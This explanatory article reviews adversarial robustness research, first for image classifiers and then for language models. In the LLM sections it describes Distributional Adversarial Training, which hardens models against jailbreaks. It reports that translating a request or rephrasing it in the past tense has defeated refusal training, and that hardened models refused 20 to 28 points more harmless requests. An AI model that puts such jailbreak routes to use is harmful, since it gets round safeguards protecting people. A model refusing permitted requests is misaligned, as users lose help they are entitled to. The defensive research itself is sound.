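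#### Robust networks still disagree with people

A larger study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), tested people on realistic images instead of pixel attacks. It searched the latent space of a generative adversarial network for images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two predicted classes for a total of 1,008 such images.

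Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on images made so that it and another classifier would disagree. Exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given choice, so the four must average 50%, and the result shows only that none did clearly better than the others. Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Ordinary adversarial training thus leaves errors on a learned manifold even in leading classifiers, as Xiao and colleagues found for older ones.

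### The accuracy cost in 2026

RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack. The newest entry in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison dated from 2024, so the best figures are still two years old. The table shows the most robust model on each data set. The last column gives the average accuracy loss over all robust models that could be compared with a normally trained network of identical architecture.

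| Data set and budget | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Best normally trained model | Difference in clean accuracy | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 21.0 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 12.2 points | 8.5 points |

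The difference from the best normal model overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the two models also differ in architecture and often in training data. The leading adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model is a wide residual network, so a closer comparison is a normally trained WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 96.0%, or 2.4 points more. But that baseline trained without generated images, which might have raised its accuracy as well. Adversarial training therefore probably lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by between 2 and 6 points at present.

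Bunzel reports that the leading CIFAR-100 model is 20.2 points less accurate than a network of similar architecture, but the baseline used, 95.34%, appears to be a CIFAR-10 accuracy. The leading model is 5.6 points below the 80.75% that WideResNet-28-10 reaches on CIFAR-100 with normal training.

One robust ImageNet model had a clean accuracy 0.4 points above its matched baseline. But Bunzel used the originally published training recipes for these baselines, not the improved ones, so this is weak evidence that any model can be made robust without losing accuracy.

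#### Do the leading models use a manifold?

None of the leading entries appears to restrict its training attacks to a manifold. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of PGD with the full pixel budget, as do Bartoldson and colleagues. On all three data sets, the top model is a version of MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network's internal features after training. The ImageNet version uses the Swin-L architecture, and the robust Swin-L that Reznik and colleagues tested was trained with three steps of ordinary PGD.

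According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), the RobustBench leaderboard does not accept defences that depend on randomness or run an optimisation when they classify an image, because stronger attacks have often broken such defences. This excludes many methods that use a generative model to project an attacked image back to the manifold, but not on-manifold adversarial training, because it produces an ordinary classifier.

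Huang and colleagues still treat the recipe of Wang and colleagues as the state of the art and add a second use of the diffusion model. While a diffusion model removes noise from an image, its inner layers compute features that describe the image's content. The new training objective rewards the classifier when its features for an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's features for the original:

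$$L = L_{\text{adversarial}} - \lambda\,\cos\left(g(h_{\text{classifier}}(x+\delta)),\ h_{\text{diffusion}}(x)\right)$$

The small network g translates between the two sets of features, and the diffusion model receives a slightly noisy copy of x. The attacks are again ordinary PGD. Huang and colleagues report higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

"Geometry-Aware Adversarial Training" also examines the trained networks with methods from Gorton and Lewis. Both the generated images and the new term made the networks' features easier to separate. This fits the idea that adversarial training works partly by reducing superposition, and suggests that learned generative models can help reduce it without specifying the direction of the attack.

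### Why text has no manifold

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. There is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so text cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. The possible inputs are isolated points, which form a manifold of dimension zero with no tangent directions for an attack to follow.

The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and an attacker in a simulation can change these numbers gradually. But almost none of the altered embeddings correspond to a token, so nobody could type them. Moving along a surface of realistic text therefore doesn't make sense. As with images, it is still reasonable to sample likely examples, because some token sequences are much more likely than others.

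### Distributional Adversarial Training

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) applies the sampling approach to language models. Here, adversarial training aims to make the model refuse harmful requests however users word them, rather than preserve a correct label. Models that resist elaborate attacks have often failed when a user translated a request or put it in the past tense. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training sets that contain too few natural ways of phrasing a request.

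Hu and colleagues needed more prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful response. Most language models generate text from left to right, so they predict a response from a prompt but not the reverse. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can hold the response fixed and generate the prompt. They used one to sample 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in a standard collection, and kept the 16 most effective against the model they wanted to protect, for a total of 1,600.

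Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) then perturbs the embeddings of these prompts:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{\delta}\ \log p_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\,|\,x+\delta)\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here y is the harmful response and r is a refusal. The attack searches for the change δ that makes the harmful response most likely relative to the refusal, and training lowers this worst-case relative likelihood. The KL term penalises the model for answering ordinary conversations differently from before. The attack is limited to 20 or 40 steps, but δ has practically no size limit, so the attack is even less restricted to realistic inputs than PGD on images. As with images, the generative model supplies only the starting points.

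#### A bound on the remaining error

Hu and colleagues proved that the robust loss on true prompts and the robust loss on generated prompts differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible size of the loss and ε is the average total variation distance between the true prompts for a response and the generated ones. If ε is 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1M. If ε is 1, the bound is 2M, which holds for any two distributions. Nobody knows ε for natural language, and it could easily be close to 1 for long prompts. The theorem also assumes training on all generated prompts, but the method keeps only 16 in 1,000.

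#### Robustness and refusals

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful behaviours with five kinds of attack, one of which uses prompts from a diffusion model, much like the training prompts. The table compares DAT with continuous adversarial training (CAT) and MixAT. CAT perturbs embeddings in the same way as DAT but starts from a fixed set of prompts. MixAT adds prompts optimised against the model itself. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of safe questions that look like dangerous ones. MMLU tests general knowledge.

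| Model | Training | Behaviours where any attack succeeds | Where the generated prompts succeed | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original | 100% | 98% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama3-8B | Generated prompts, no perturbation | 88% | 23% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| Llama3-8B | DAT | 36% | 32% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
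| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 100% | 99% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 93% | 92% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 75% | 75% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 18% | 14% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

DAT is by far the most robust method in the table, but nearly all of its lead comes from the attack that resembles its training prompts. On Llama3-8B, the other four attacks each succeeded on at most 13% of behaviours against CAT and at most 8% against DAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the corresponding figures were 14% and 5%, so DAT also improved robustness somewhat against other attacks. The five attacks do not include translating prompts or putting them in the past tense, although failures on such prompts motivated the method.

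Llama3-8B trained on unperturbed generated prompts remained vulnerable to other attacks, which succeeded on up to 88% of behaviours. Similarly, on-manifold training leaves image classifiers vulnerable to pixel attacks.

Hu and colleagues also trained a model on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour instead of the 16 most effective. It resisted 39% of the generated prompts, compared with 78% for the model trained on the most effective ones, when both models were equally willing to answer harmless requests. The researchers conclude that training prompts have to come from the likely part of the true distribution. But both sets of prompts came from the same diffusion model and were selected by effectiveness, not naturalness, so the result is better evidence for training on difficult examples than for training on realistic ones.

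For language models, the equivalent of lost accuracy is lost usefulness. DAT barely reduced general knowledge on Llama3-8B, but on Qwen2.5-14B it lowered the MMLU score by 1.6 points and the scores on two science tests by 3.5 and 4.6 points. Compliance with harmless requests fell much more, by 20 points on Llama3-8B and 28 on Qwen2.5-14B. With CAT, it fell by 20 points on both models, so the generated prompts made the models more robust but no more willing to answer harmless requests.

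Developers can choose a different balance by giving more weight to the KL term or running fewer attack steps. With settings where Llama3-8B still answered almost as many harmless requests as the original model, DAT made it about as robust to generated prompts as earlier adversarial training methods did, with a much lower refusal rate.
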